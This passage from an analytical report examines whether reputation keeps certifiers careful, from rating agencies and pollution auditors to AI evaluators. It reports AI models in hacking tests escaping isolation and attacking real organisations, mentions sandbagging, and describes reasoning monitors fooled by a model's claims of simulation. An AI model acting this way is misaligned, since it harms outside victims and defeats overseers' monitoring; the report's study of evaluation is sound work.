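Becker and Milbourn tested the idea by studying the growth of Fitch, the third-largest agency. As Fitch's market share rose, the ratings of Moody's and Standard & Poor's moved closer to AAA and became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. By contrast, Jeon and Lovo cite a study of insurance ratings by Doherty and colleagues, which found that Standard & Poor's applied stricter standards than A. M. Best when it entered a market Best had had to itself. This may be because a newcomer has to be strict to be noticed.

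### The honest mechanic nobody hires

Fear of a bad reputation can also push an honest expert into giving the wrong answer. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows this with a mechanic and a series of motorists, each of whom needs one repair. The details here follow *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), a lecture for an MIT course.

Half of the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Motorists can see every repair the mechanic has done but never learn whether it was the right one.

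Suppose nobody would hire a mechanic who had replaced 100 engines in a row. A good mechanic who has replaced 99 in a row by chance now gets a car that needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he loses his business, so he does a tune-up instead to prove he is not a bad mechanic. Motorists can work this out, and they will not hire a mechanic who has replaced 99 engines in a row, because he will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. The same reasoning then applies after 98, after 97, and so on back to his first customer. In the end nobody hires him, even if almost all mechanics are good.

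The problem gets worse as the mechanic becomes more patient. Suppose a motorist gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one, and motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Then nobody will hire a mechanic who values tomorrow's customer at more than three-quarters of today's. If motorists sometimes refuse even a mechanic they know to be good, he may get some work, but his gains still shrink towards nothing as his patience increases.

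The public suspects a careful certifier of passing everything, so after a long run of approvals the certifier might refuse a sound product or fill its report with warnings just to look strict. Rarer faults would make the suspicion harder to escape. A careful certifier passes 20 products in a row about 15% of the time if one in ten is faulty, and 98% of the time if one in 1,000 is. Ely and Välimäki did not study this case, and their result may not carry over exactly, because the two repairs in their model are needed equally often. But their motorists never learn whether a repair was right, and similarly, a certifier's clients rarely learn whether an approval was right when disasters are very rare.

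### What people reward

All three models assume that customers reason correctly from what they see, but voters, at least, don't seem to. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal spending on natural disasters in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters could see the relief arrive, but they couldn't see the damage that preparation had prevented.

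People also judge a decision partly by its result, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles for money to students, who rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it had turned out well. The students who were asked said the outcome should not count, but it influenced their ratings anyway. If clients judge certifiers in the same way, a certifier that skipped a test will look competent as long as nothing goes wrong, and a careful one that has been unlucky will look careless.

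Clients and the public can also be misled by admiring the most successful certifiers. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that the best performers are sometimes less able than those just behind them, because an extreme result can indicate that luck played a large part. Similarly, the most profitable certifiers can be the lax ones. In the illustrative model, 814 careful certifiers and 37 lax ones still have clean records after five years. Each careful one has earned $10 million and each lax one $30 million, so a ranking of these 851 firms by profit would put the 37 lax ones at the top.

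### Top marks before a disaster

In late July 2011, an auditor gave the packing house at Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, a score of 96% and the grade "superior". The farm had hired Primus Labs, which passed the job to a subcontractor. Within weeks, people across the United States were falling ill with listeria from the farm's cantaloupes. The official count was 147 illnesses, including 33 deaths. Government investigators later found pools of water on the packing house floor and equipment that was hard to clean. The audit alone doesn't show whether the auditor was lax or conscientiously followed a poor checklist.

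The farm went bankrupt, and the two brothers who owned it pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Victims' families sued Primus Labs, but the company continued to audit produce growers.

Credit rating agencies have made similar mistakes on a much larger scale. Jeon and Lovo recall that all three major agencies rated Enron's debt as safe enough for cautious investors until a few days before its bankruptcy in 2001. They still gave the investment bank Lehman Brothers that rating on the morning it went bankrupt in 2008.

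The rating agencies had also given AAA ratings to about 60% of structured products, which banks made by bundling mortgages and other loans and dividing the bundles into slices of different risk. Less than 1% of ordinary corporate bonds had that rating. Fitch's model assumed in 2007 that house prices would keep rising, and a fall of 2% would have broken it. When prices did fall, Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices. Over the longer run, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, agencies downgraded structured products more than ten times as often as they upgraded them. Unbiased ratings should have led to roughly equal numbers of upgrades and downgrades.

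After the crash, anyone could measure this bias because there were so many ratings. It was much harder to see beforehand because most of the products depended on the same housing market and so looked safe at the same time. The agencies may well have believed in their models, since investors could be equally optimistic.

Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch lost much of their reputation but little of their power. Around 2010 they had about 95% of the market, although the SEC had recognised seven more agencies between 2003 and 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal regulators to stop relying on ratings, but many private contracts and investment guidelines still required them, so borrowers still needed ratings.

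### Staff, missions and long lives

Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation works even in this industry. In their model, it ensures that ratings reflect a sound assessment of the borrower, although some distortion remains because borrowers can hide ratings they don't like. They point to regulators' reliance on ratings as a source of trouble. Their argument challenges the premise that laxity is profitable, and the Lehman and AAA cases don't refute it, because the agencies involved were selling regulatory licences as well as information. But debts default often enough, at least in ordinary years, for investors to learn from defaults, while bridges and submarines may fail too rarely for clients to learn in the same way.

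Other defenders of certifiers argue that people don't judge them only by outcomes. Clients and the public may see only the record, but a certifier's staff know which tests they skipped, and other professionals hear about it. At the foundry in Tacoma, Elaine Thomas's intended successor noticed the suspicious results. Repeat clients can also learn how a certifier works. Ely and Välimäki found that the honest mechanic can avoid his losses when everyone involved has long-run objectives, so a fleet owner who brings him cars for years might keep him in business where one-time motorists would not.

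This reply is strong where the repeat client would suffer from a missed fault, as a shipbuilder buying steel would. It is much weaker for California's motorists, who returned to the inspectors that passed them. Staff can also keep quiet for a long time, as the 19 years of altered tests at Sapa showed.

Some certifiers care about more than money, which weakens the premise that profitable laxity is tempting. In Ely and Välimäki's model of mechanics, with the same payoffs as before, Wolitzky's calculation implies that motorists will always hire if more than a third of mechanics do the right repair regardless of their reputation. If only a few do, the good mechanic's fear of looking bad can still ruin the market.

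Mission-driven certifiers also have to pay their staff. If the fee fell to $250,000, a careful certifier issuing 20 certificates a year would lose $1 million. A charity or government might cover that loss, but an ordinary firm could not for long. And people who believe in their mission may find it especially easy to believe that their own methods work.

Another objection to the premise that laxity pays is that a long-lived certifier has more to lose. An owner whose discount rate is below the break-even rate does better by being careful. Jeon and Lovo's model partly supports this. In it, an agency with no competitors and enough patience can be truthful, and investors eventually learn how accurate it is. But a newcomer that has to prove itself within a fixed time cannot credibly promise to be truthful, and investors learn nothing about its accuracy. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn similarly expect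 a firm to stop investing when it is close to going out of business. Clients of old, secure certifiers therefore have more reason to rely on this argument than clients of new ones, unless the old certifiers are so trusted that a disaster would barely hurt them.

In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic used recalls and the resulting falls in share prices to estimate that reputation accounts for 8.3% of a firm's value. After a recall, the firm's price and value drop, then rise steadily until the next defect. A certifier has few assets apart from its name, so if its clients can switch to another certifier, it should lose a much larger share of its value when that name is damaged.

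## Whether the argument holds for AI evaluators in 2026

AI evaluators, like other certifiers, have little to lose besides their reputations. Whether that keeps them careful depends on the same four conditions that apply to boiler inspectors and auditors: disasters are rare, people judge certifiers by outcomes, laxity is profitable until a disaster happens, and punishment afterwards is limited. Evaluators meet these conditions to different degrees, partly because some work for fees and others work for charities or governments.

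### Saving effort without changing the report

Developers often ask an evaluator whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. A model rarely shows its full ability on the first request. Testers have to rephrase the task, supply tools, allow repeated attempts and sometimes train the model further, a process they call elicitation. An evaluator can do a great deal of elicitation or very little, and either way truthfully report that it found no dangerous capability.

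Suppose a model can carry out an attack but succeeds only once in 200 attempts. An evaluator that makes 20 attempts has a 9.5% chance of seeing a success, while one that makes 1,000 has a 99.3% chance. If both see only failures, they could describe the result in the same words, even though the longer test is much stronger evidence. A reader who thought beforehand that one model in ten had this ability should lower that estimate only to 9.1% after 20 failures, but to below 0.1% after 1,000.

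Extra attempts don't help if the testers are trying the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour a test uncovers is only a lower bound on how badly the system might behave. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. So "no dangerous capability found" may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to draw it out, or that the model held back. A reader who knew the methods could judge which is most likely, but published reports often leave them out.

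Evaluators can also save time. Their assessments rarely last more than a few weeks and often last only days, whereas certification in aviation or nuclear power takes months. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for leading developers, says in its statement *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the typical turnaround is 48 to 72 hours, for work that involves thousands of simulations. Developers have a large say in the timing, so a hurried evaluator isn't necessarily lax, but it becomes lax if it lets readers assume that its work was thorough.

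An evaluator can also save effort by narrowing the scope of its work. A developer runs many models and many versions of each, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a report can be right about the version it covers but misleading about the company. An evaluator might test a well-protected public product while a riskier version runs inside the company, or finish its work a week before the developer connects the model to new tools or relaxes a filter.

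The easiest check is to ask the developer. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The American aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, and two crashes killed 346 people. AI evaluators rely on developers for facts they cannot see themselves, such as how a model was trained and whether customers will get the version being tested. Some providers have switched to weaker versions when their servers were overloaded, without telling the testers.

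AI evaluators have no agreed point at which the job is complete, so their laxness is less obvious than that of a boiler inspector who never leaves his car. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that no hard standards define sufficient testing. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, has an interest in showing that the field needs more structure. But if Brown is right, outsiders will struggle to prove that an evaluator was lax, and its own staff can easily believe they did enough.

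### What each level of assurance can rule out

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to declare how deep their checks went, using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
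| 2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's workings, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered hardware |
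| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 1 already feasible and level 2 feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon.

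The sample conclusion for level 1 comes from an imagined auditor who spent three weeks querying a system and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An evaluator that did three weeks of competent work and wrote this would be careful, because the verdict implies no more work than that. At level 2, the auditor might report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its rules for releasing the model.

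If evaluators adopted the scale, readers could tell from the stated level whether an audit had a narrow scope or shallow access, but not how hard the evaluator worked within that level. An auditor that interviewed five people instead of 50, or reproduced only the easiest of the company's tests, could still claim level 2. The higher levels offer some protection. At level 3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself, and at level 4, several independently chosen teams would check the same company. But audits so far have been at level 1, where the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust and nobody routinely audits the auditor.

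### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Money for AI evaluation comes from philanthropy, developers' fees and, for the government institutes, taxes. How much an evaluator gains from being lax depends on which of these sources it relies on. Developers mostly take part voluntarily, under confidential contracts that they negotiate separately with each evaluator.

Among AI evaluators, a firm that charges for its work is closest to the illustrative model of the two certifiers. If it charges $600,000 for a level 1 assessment that costs $500,000 to do carefully and $300,000 to do badly, laxity triples its profit, as in the model. Apart from the range of costs, these figures are invented. But the main expenses in elicitation are skilled people and computing time, and a firm can easily use less of both.

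Fees also give the evaluator a reason to please the developer. Weil compares developers who choose among competing evaluators to the bond issuers who shopped for the most lenient rating agency before 2008. Brundage and colleagues say payment must not depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an evaluator may still expect future work to depend on a favourable finding. Some accounting rules treat an auditor's independence as doubtful when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI evaluator could struggle to stay under that limit because there are so few frontier developers to work for.

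Some developers hire evaluators to find problems. A company about to release a model may badly want to know whether criminals could use it, because a missed weakness could embarrass the company within days. Developers also run their own tests, so an outside firm that consistently found less than the in-house team would look like a waste of money. Developers have less reason to want a careful evaluator if they mainly want an outside name in the system card, or if the harm would fall on strangers.

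METR and Apollo Research, which Brundage and colleagues count as nonprofits, have no owners who would profit from skipping a test. But a nonprofit can gain access by being lenient. Developers decide who sees a model before release, so an evaluator may feel pressure to soften a finding or leave it unpublished in order to be invited back. Both organizations also have small staffs, roughly 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo, and can cover more models by doing less on each one. People who believe their work reduces the risk of catastrophe may sincerely conclude that a thin evaluation is better than none, especially if a more compliant evaluator would take their place.

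Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which has over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, so a developer can't threaten to withhold a fee, and no official gets richer by testing less. But the institute still needs developers to cooperate, and a government may want good relations with a valuable industry. Brundage and colleagues worry more about skill. Governments struggle to match private salaries and keep specialists, and an overseer that doesn't understand a system can end up approving whatever the company proposes. A weak government evaluator is therefore more likely to be unskilled than lax, although its reports would look much the same either way.

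### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rival developers began searching their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that its staff found in 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. Irregular had built the test environments for all three.

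The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published a malicious software package in a public repository, and fifteen real systems installed and ran it during the hour or so it was available.

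Other developers had similar cases. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an outside organisation. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), in a letter about the incident, attributes the open internet connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Willison (2026), a blogger who collects such cases, quotes OpenAI's account of a test at Irregular in which a model exploited a real website, "mistaking it to be part of the simulated environment". On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

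Irregular's error went unnoticed for months. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review in July, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its staff found that one in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

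The incidents were hard to spot because they were rare and came late. Irregular estimates that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Its logs were full of simulated attacks, so a real one hardly stood out. Automated monitoring may not solve this. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found they would have missed the incident with the malicious package, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

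These facts do not show whether Irregular was lax, unlucky or unskilled. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, was more sympathetic and said a tester could follow every best practice and still need new ones. Irregular says it normally checks its fictional names against real companies and that this check failed because the real domain was little known. Anthropic accepts that either company could have verified the connection before the tests.

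Irregular and its client Anthropic also counted the failures differently. Irregular wrote that all the later disclosures by its customers concerned the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. Anthropic wrote that its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. The Record quotes a critic who accused Irregular of treating a shared cause as a single incident. A track record compiled from Irregular's account alone would probably include fewer failures than Anthropic counted.

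Anthropic also revised its account. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to bad behaviour by the models, mostly because the models' written reasoning treated the targets as simulated. After weeks of further analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. An evaluator that accepted the July statement would have repeated a conclusion that Anthropic soon withdrew.

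Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents, because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. When its staff later simulated such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so the fault was easy to find once they knew which test to run. A careful evaluator could have missed it for the same reason, which means a lax evaluator that missed it could give the same explanation.

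### Are these disasters, and are disasters rare?

These incidents happened while evaluators were still testing the models, before release, and the tests themselves caused the harm, so none was a disaster in a certified system. The testers had also deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic estimates that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it first reported, although it is judging its own product. The known damage was limited to a handful of organisations.

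These reports do not yet identify a dangerous system that an evaluator wrongly approved. The events they describe are better described as near misses, which Brundage and colleagues regard as frequent early warnings of worse failures.

Whether failures are rare depends on what the evaluator vouched for. AI systems often make mistakes in public, so an evaluator that vouched for a chatbot's accuracy would soon hear from disappointed users, much as an audit firm's leniency shows up every year in its clients' published accounts. A verdict that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon is more like a certificate for submarine steel. It may be wrong for years, and the public will not find out unless somebody builds such a weapon with the model's help.

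AI evaluators face a check that boiler inspectors do not. Once a model is on sale, thousands of researchers, hobbyists and criminals can probe it. If one of them draws out an ability that an evaluator missed, the evaluator looks careless even if no disaster has happened. Laxity is therefore harder to hide in AI than in most trades. But outsiders normally get the version with safeguards, so they can't easily test what the model could do without them. Developers also change their systems often, so an evaluator can reply that it tested a different version.

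The frequent changes also prevent evaluators from building a long record. Under the illustrative model, a client needs to see 331 clean certificates before the odds favour "careful" by 20 to 1. An evaluator that assessed ten frontier models a year would take about 33 years to issue that many, and by then most of the verdicts would concern obsolete models. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

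Clients therefore judge evaluators by reputation instead of outcomes. Fathom reports that large companies looking for an evaluator mostly rely on personal networks and call one of a few recognised names. Brown says he feels bad for clients because they can't tell from outside which firms can do the work. Some developers don't name their evaluators. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without identifying the assessor, so if one of its models caused a disaster, the public might be able to blame only Google.

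Irregular had to change its methods after the incidents. According to Semafor, it cut off internet access for all the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a better way to contain them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused all outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them on stricter terms. Evaluators must now seal the test environment and verify the seal before each evaluation. They must also confirm that the exercise has a solution, tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and monitor it in real time.

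These terms show that developers can enforce care when they want to. However, Anthropic tightened the rules on containment, where a failure had embarrassed it. An evaluator that missed a dangerous ability would not embarrass its client until somebody used the ability. Anthropic was also gentle with Irregular in public, thanking the company, sharing the blame and writing that it looked forward to their joint work on security.

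### Laws that leave the choice with developers

A law could change these incentives by requiring evaluations or by deciding who picks the evaluator. So far, lawmakers have mostly tried to require evaluations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to get independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

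In the United States, the main proposals would license private "independent verification organisations", which would compete to certify developers. Weil surveyed these proposals at the end of July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced that month, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut had already enacted a pilot scheme under which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia had told a state commission to study the idea.

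California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by an accredited private body. Weil reported that the bill had failed in that session and expected similar bills to return.

Under all these American schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their verifier. A certificate that protects its holder in court is also valuable even if nobody believes it, which is how rating agencies kept their business after 2008. Supporters reply that the state can revoke the licence of a verifier that is too lenient. Weil answers that this requires a public body with enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers, and governments were outsourcing the work because they lacked it. He would rather make developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk.

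Connecticut's limit of five verifiers might help keep them honest. McLennan and Park found that auditors stay honest only if something protects their fees from competition, and the limit could do that. But it could also leave developers with so few alternatives that a verifier would keep its clients after a serious failure, as the largest audit firms have.

Some private contracts already give evaluators more access than these laws would guarantee. Anthropic's agreement with METR about the hacking incidents covers transcripts from outside the period in question and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can agree to extend it. This is unusually deep access for an outside evaluator, but Anthropic chose METR and signed voluntarily, and a developer with more to hide could have refused.

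### Where the four conditions hold

All four conditions plausibly hold for paid evaluators who judge rare, catastrophic dangers. Skipping elicitation saves money immediately, clients seldom see how much was done, and nobody has settled who is liable when a system that passed an evaluation later causes harm. The main obstacles to a lax firm are its clients' own tests and the outsiders who probe released models. Both work better for hacking, where people constantly try to make models misbehave, than for biological weapons, where few people can safely check.

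The second half of the argument, that laxity is profitable, applies less well to nonprofits because the break-even formula compares profits, which a nonprofit's staff don't keep. Leniency can still bring a nonprofit access and let it cover more models, but losing its reputation would hurt it badly, since donors and developers could both leave. I expect a lax nonprofit to be self-deceived rather than cynical, and giving more weight to the future would not correct self-deception.

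The profit argument fits government institutes worst. Their staff gain little from skipping work, and an institute doesn't go bankrupt after a disaster, so the fear of losing future fees doesn't affect how careful they are. Bad evaluations there are more likely to come from lack of skill, political pressure or dependence on voluntary access.

A clean record is as uninformative about a government institute as about a paid firm, whatever their motives. Telling a careful evaluator from a careless one takes other evidence, such as whether it finds deliberately planted faults.

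## Telling certifiers apart before a disaster

Foster and Young advised skilled fund managers to give investors something besides returns to verify. Certifiers can do this more easily than fund managers, because careful checking leaves traces that others can examine. This evidence can build up in months instead of decades, although a lax certifier can try to fake it.

### Repeating the work

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, but the rules looked strict in other respects. Each audit team had to be recertified every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and risked losing its licence for a false report.

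Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that an audit report could cost as little as $200 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The average price was about $480, but the pollution measurements for a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors were presumably not taking all of them.

Working with the board, the economists randomly chose half of all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and put them under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks and without warning. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

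Near the end, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old rules, which those plants' auditors did not expect. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings, about 73%, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors had also overstated the pollution of some very clean plants, probably because writing down a safe-looking number is cheaper than measuring.

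Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The board punishes those plants hardest, so they had the most to lose from an honest report. But 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges', so some false reporting continued.

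Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. Because a firm can be lax at one factory and fairly careful at the next, looking for careful firms may be the wrong approach for a client. The experiment is better evidence that re-checks and independent pay make certifiers careful than that they reveal which certifiers were already careful.

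Still, re-checks can expose lax work quickly. About 29% of readings were false passes under the old rules, compared with about 5% under the new ones. If those were the rates for a lax and a careful auditor, ten re-checked readings without a false pass would favour "careful" by about 17 to 1. The ten should come from different plants, because readings from one plant tend to be wrong together.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors can take higher pay without reporting more accurately, and re-checks do little to deter lenient auditing if factories still choose their auditors and prefer lenient ones. Reported pollution did jump when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but the researchers had not randomised that change.

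Factories knew the audit dates and could run their filters properly on the day. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might also begin to collude with the auditors, which a two-year experiment could easily miss. The board was convinced enough to require random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and it also required double-checks of the auditors' work, according to Harvard's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State*.

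Gujarat was an easy case in one respect, because more than 40% of readings were truly over the limit. If one product in 1,000 is faulty and an inspector certifies everything without looking, a perfect re-check of 100 of his certificates has a 9.5% chance of finding a fault. When faults are rare, the two inspectors' verdicts will nearly always agree, so the second inspector has to compare measurements, such as the thickness of a boiler's wall.

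### Reading the certifier's files

A reviewer can find missing tests in a certifier's files even when the product was sound. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reviews American auditors' work in this way. PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* counts an audit as seriously deficient if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. Doing so is close to the definition of a lax certifier, and it counts as a deficiency even if the company's accounts were correct.

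Audit deficiencies are common enough to measure. Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) gives rates across all inspected firms of 29% in 2020, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) gives the figures for the six largest firms.

| Share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
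|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

If a careful firm had deficiencies in 5% of its audits and a lax one in 35%, eight audits without a deficiency would be about 21 times as likely at the careful firm. The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each of the four biggest firms in 2025, and 29 and 27 at the other two. Samples of that size can reveal large differences but not small ones. The gap between Deloitte and KPMG could easily be due to chance, but a firm with the big four's combined rate of 8% would have at least ten deficient audits out of 29, as BDO did, less than once in 10,000 times.

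BDO's inspection results do not show that it is lax. Inspectors pick most audits because they look risky, and a firm with more difficult clients would do worse with the same effort. The PCAOB warns that its samples are not representative and that results are not necessarily comparable between firms or over time. EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but a change in what the inspectors chose to examine could also have contributed.

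Better evidence that inspection improves auditors' work comes from foreign auditors of companies registered in the United States. The PCAOB was allowed to inspect only some of them, and a study found that those it could inspect did higher-quality audits. The study is cited in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of what AI could learn from audits in other fields.

A lax certifier that knows which files the inspectors will open can repair them beforehand. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission because some of its staff had obtained the PCAOB's confidential inspection plans and altered past audit work. A certifier can also fabricate the file from the start, as the New York weld inspectors allegedly did with their duplicate X-rays. Surprise inspections make both harder. Raji and colleagues describe a study of 205 English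 hospitals in which patients found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods.

AI evaluators would be fairly easy to inspect because their tests run on computers that can log every attempt. Two evaluators might publish the same sentence after very different amounts of work, but a reviewer could see the difference in their logs. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and Stein and colleagues want government AI institutes to review other evaluators' work. A reviewer would need access to logs that evaluators now hold under confidential contracts with developers, and the skill to tell 1,000 serious attempts from one feeble attempt repeated 1,000 times.

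### Planting faults

A client can also deliberately put a fault into an item and see whether the certifier finds it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by the economist David Rahman (2012), which proposed paying a monitor according to whether it reports changes its employer has secretly made. They regarded their own re-checks as a substitute for this, since pollution already varies unpredictably.

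Suppose a careful certifier finds 90% of planted faults, a lax one finds 50%, and a given certifier is equally likely to be either. If it then finds all five planted faults in a test, it is (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19, times as likely to be careful as lax.

| Planted faults found, out of 5 | Careful certifiers with this result | Lax certifiers with this result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 19 to 1 for "careful" |
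| 4 | 33% | 16% | 2 to 1 for "careful" |
| 3 | 7% | 31% | 4 to 1 for "lax" |
| 2 or fewer | 1% | 50% | 58 to 1 for "lax" |

In the illustrative model, it took 331 clean certificates, or more than 16 years, to reach 20 to 1. Each planted fault that a certifier finds is as strong evidence as 65 clean certificates. If disasters were ten times rarer, it would equal about 650, because each clean certificate would be weaker evidence but the planted fault would be just as strong. A client can therefore use planted faults to test certifiers when disasters are rare and the track record is least useful.

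The test's reliability depends on how accurately we guess the share of faults that lax certifiers find. If they find 80% instead of 50%, finding five out of five favours "careful" by less than 2 to 1. A certifier would then have to find 25 out of 25 to reach 19 to 1, and only 7% of careful ones would manage it.

Airports have used the method for years. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether he caught it. This tests only how well he reads the screen, but undercover agents can test the whole checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that agents of the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

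Forensic laboratories usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, so they can assign their best analyst and take extra time. The Houston Forensic Science Center instead mixes invented cases with real ones. Hundl and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that its quality staff submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts had completed 901 and recognised only 51 of those as tests. So blind testing is practical even when the fakes must fool experts. But the laboratory was testing its own analysts, and a lax laboratory could decline to run such a programme or invent easy cases.

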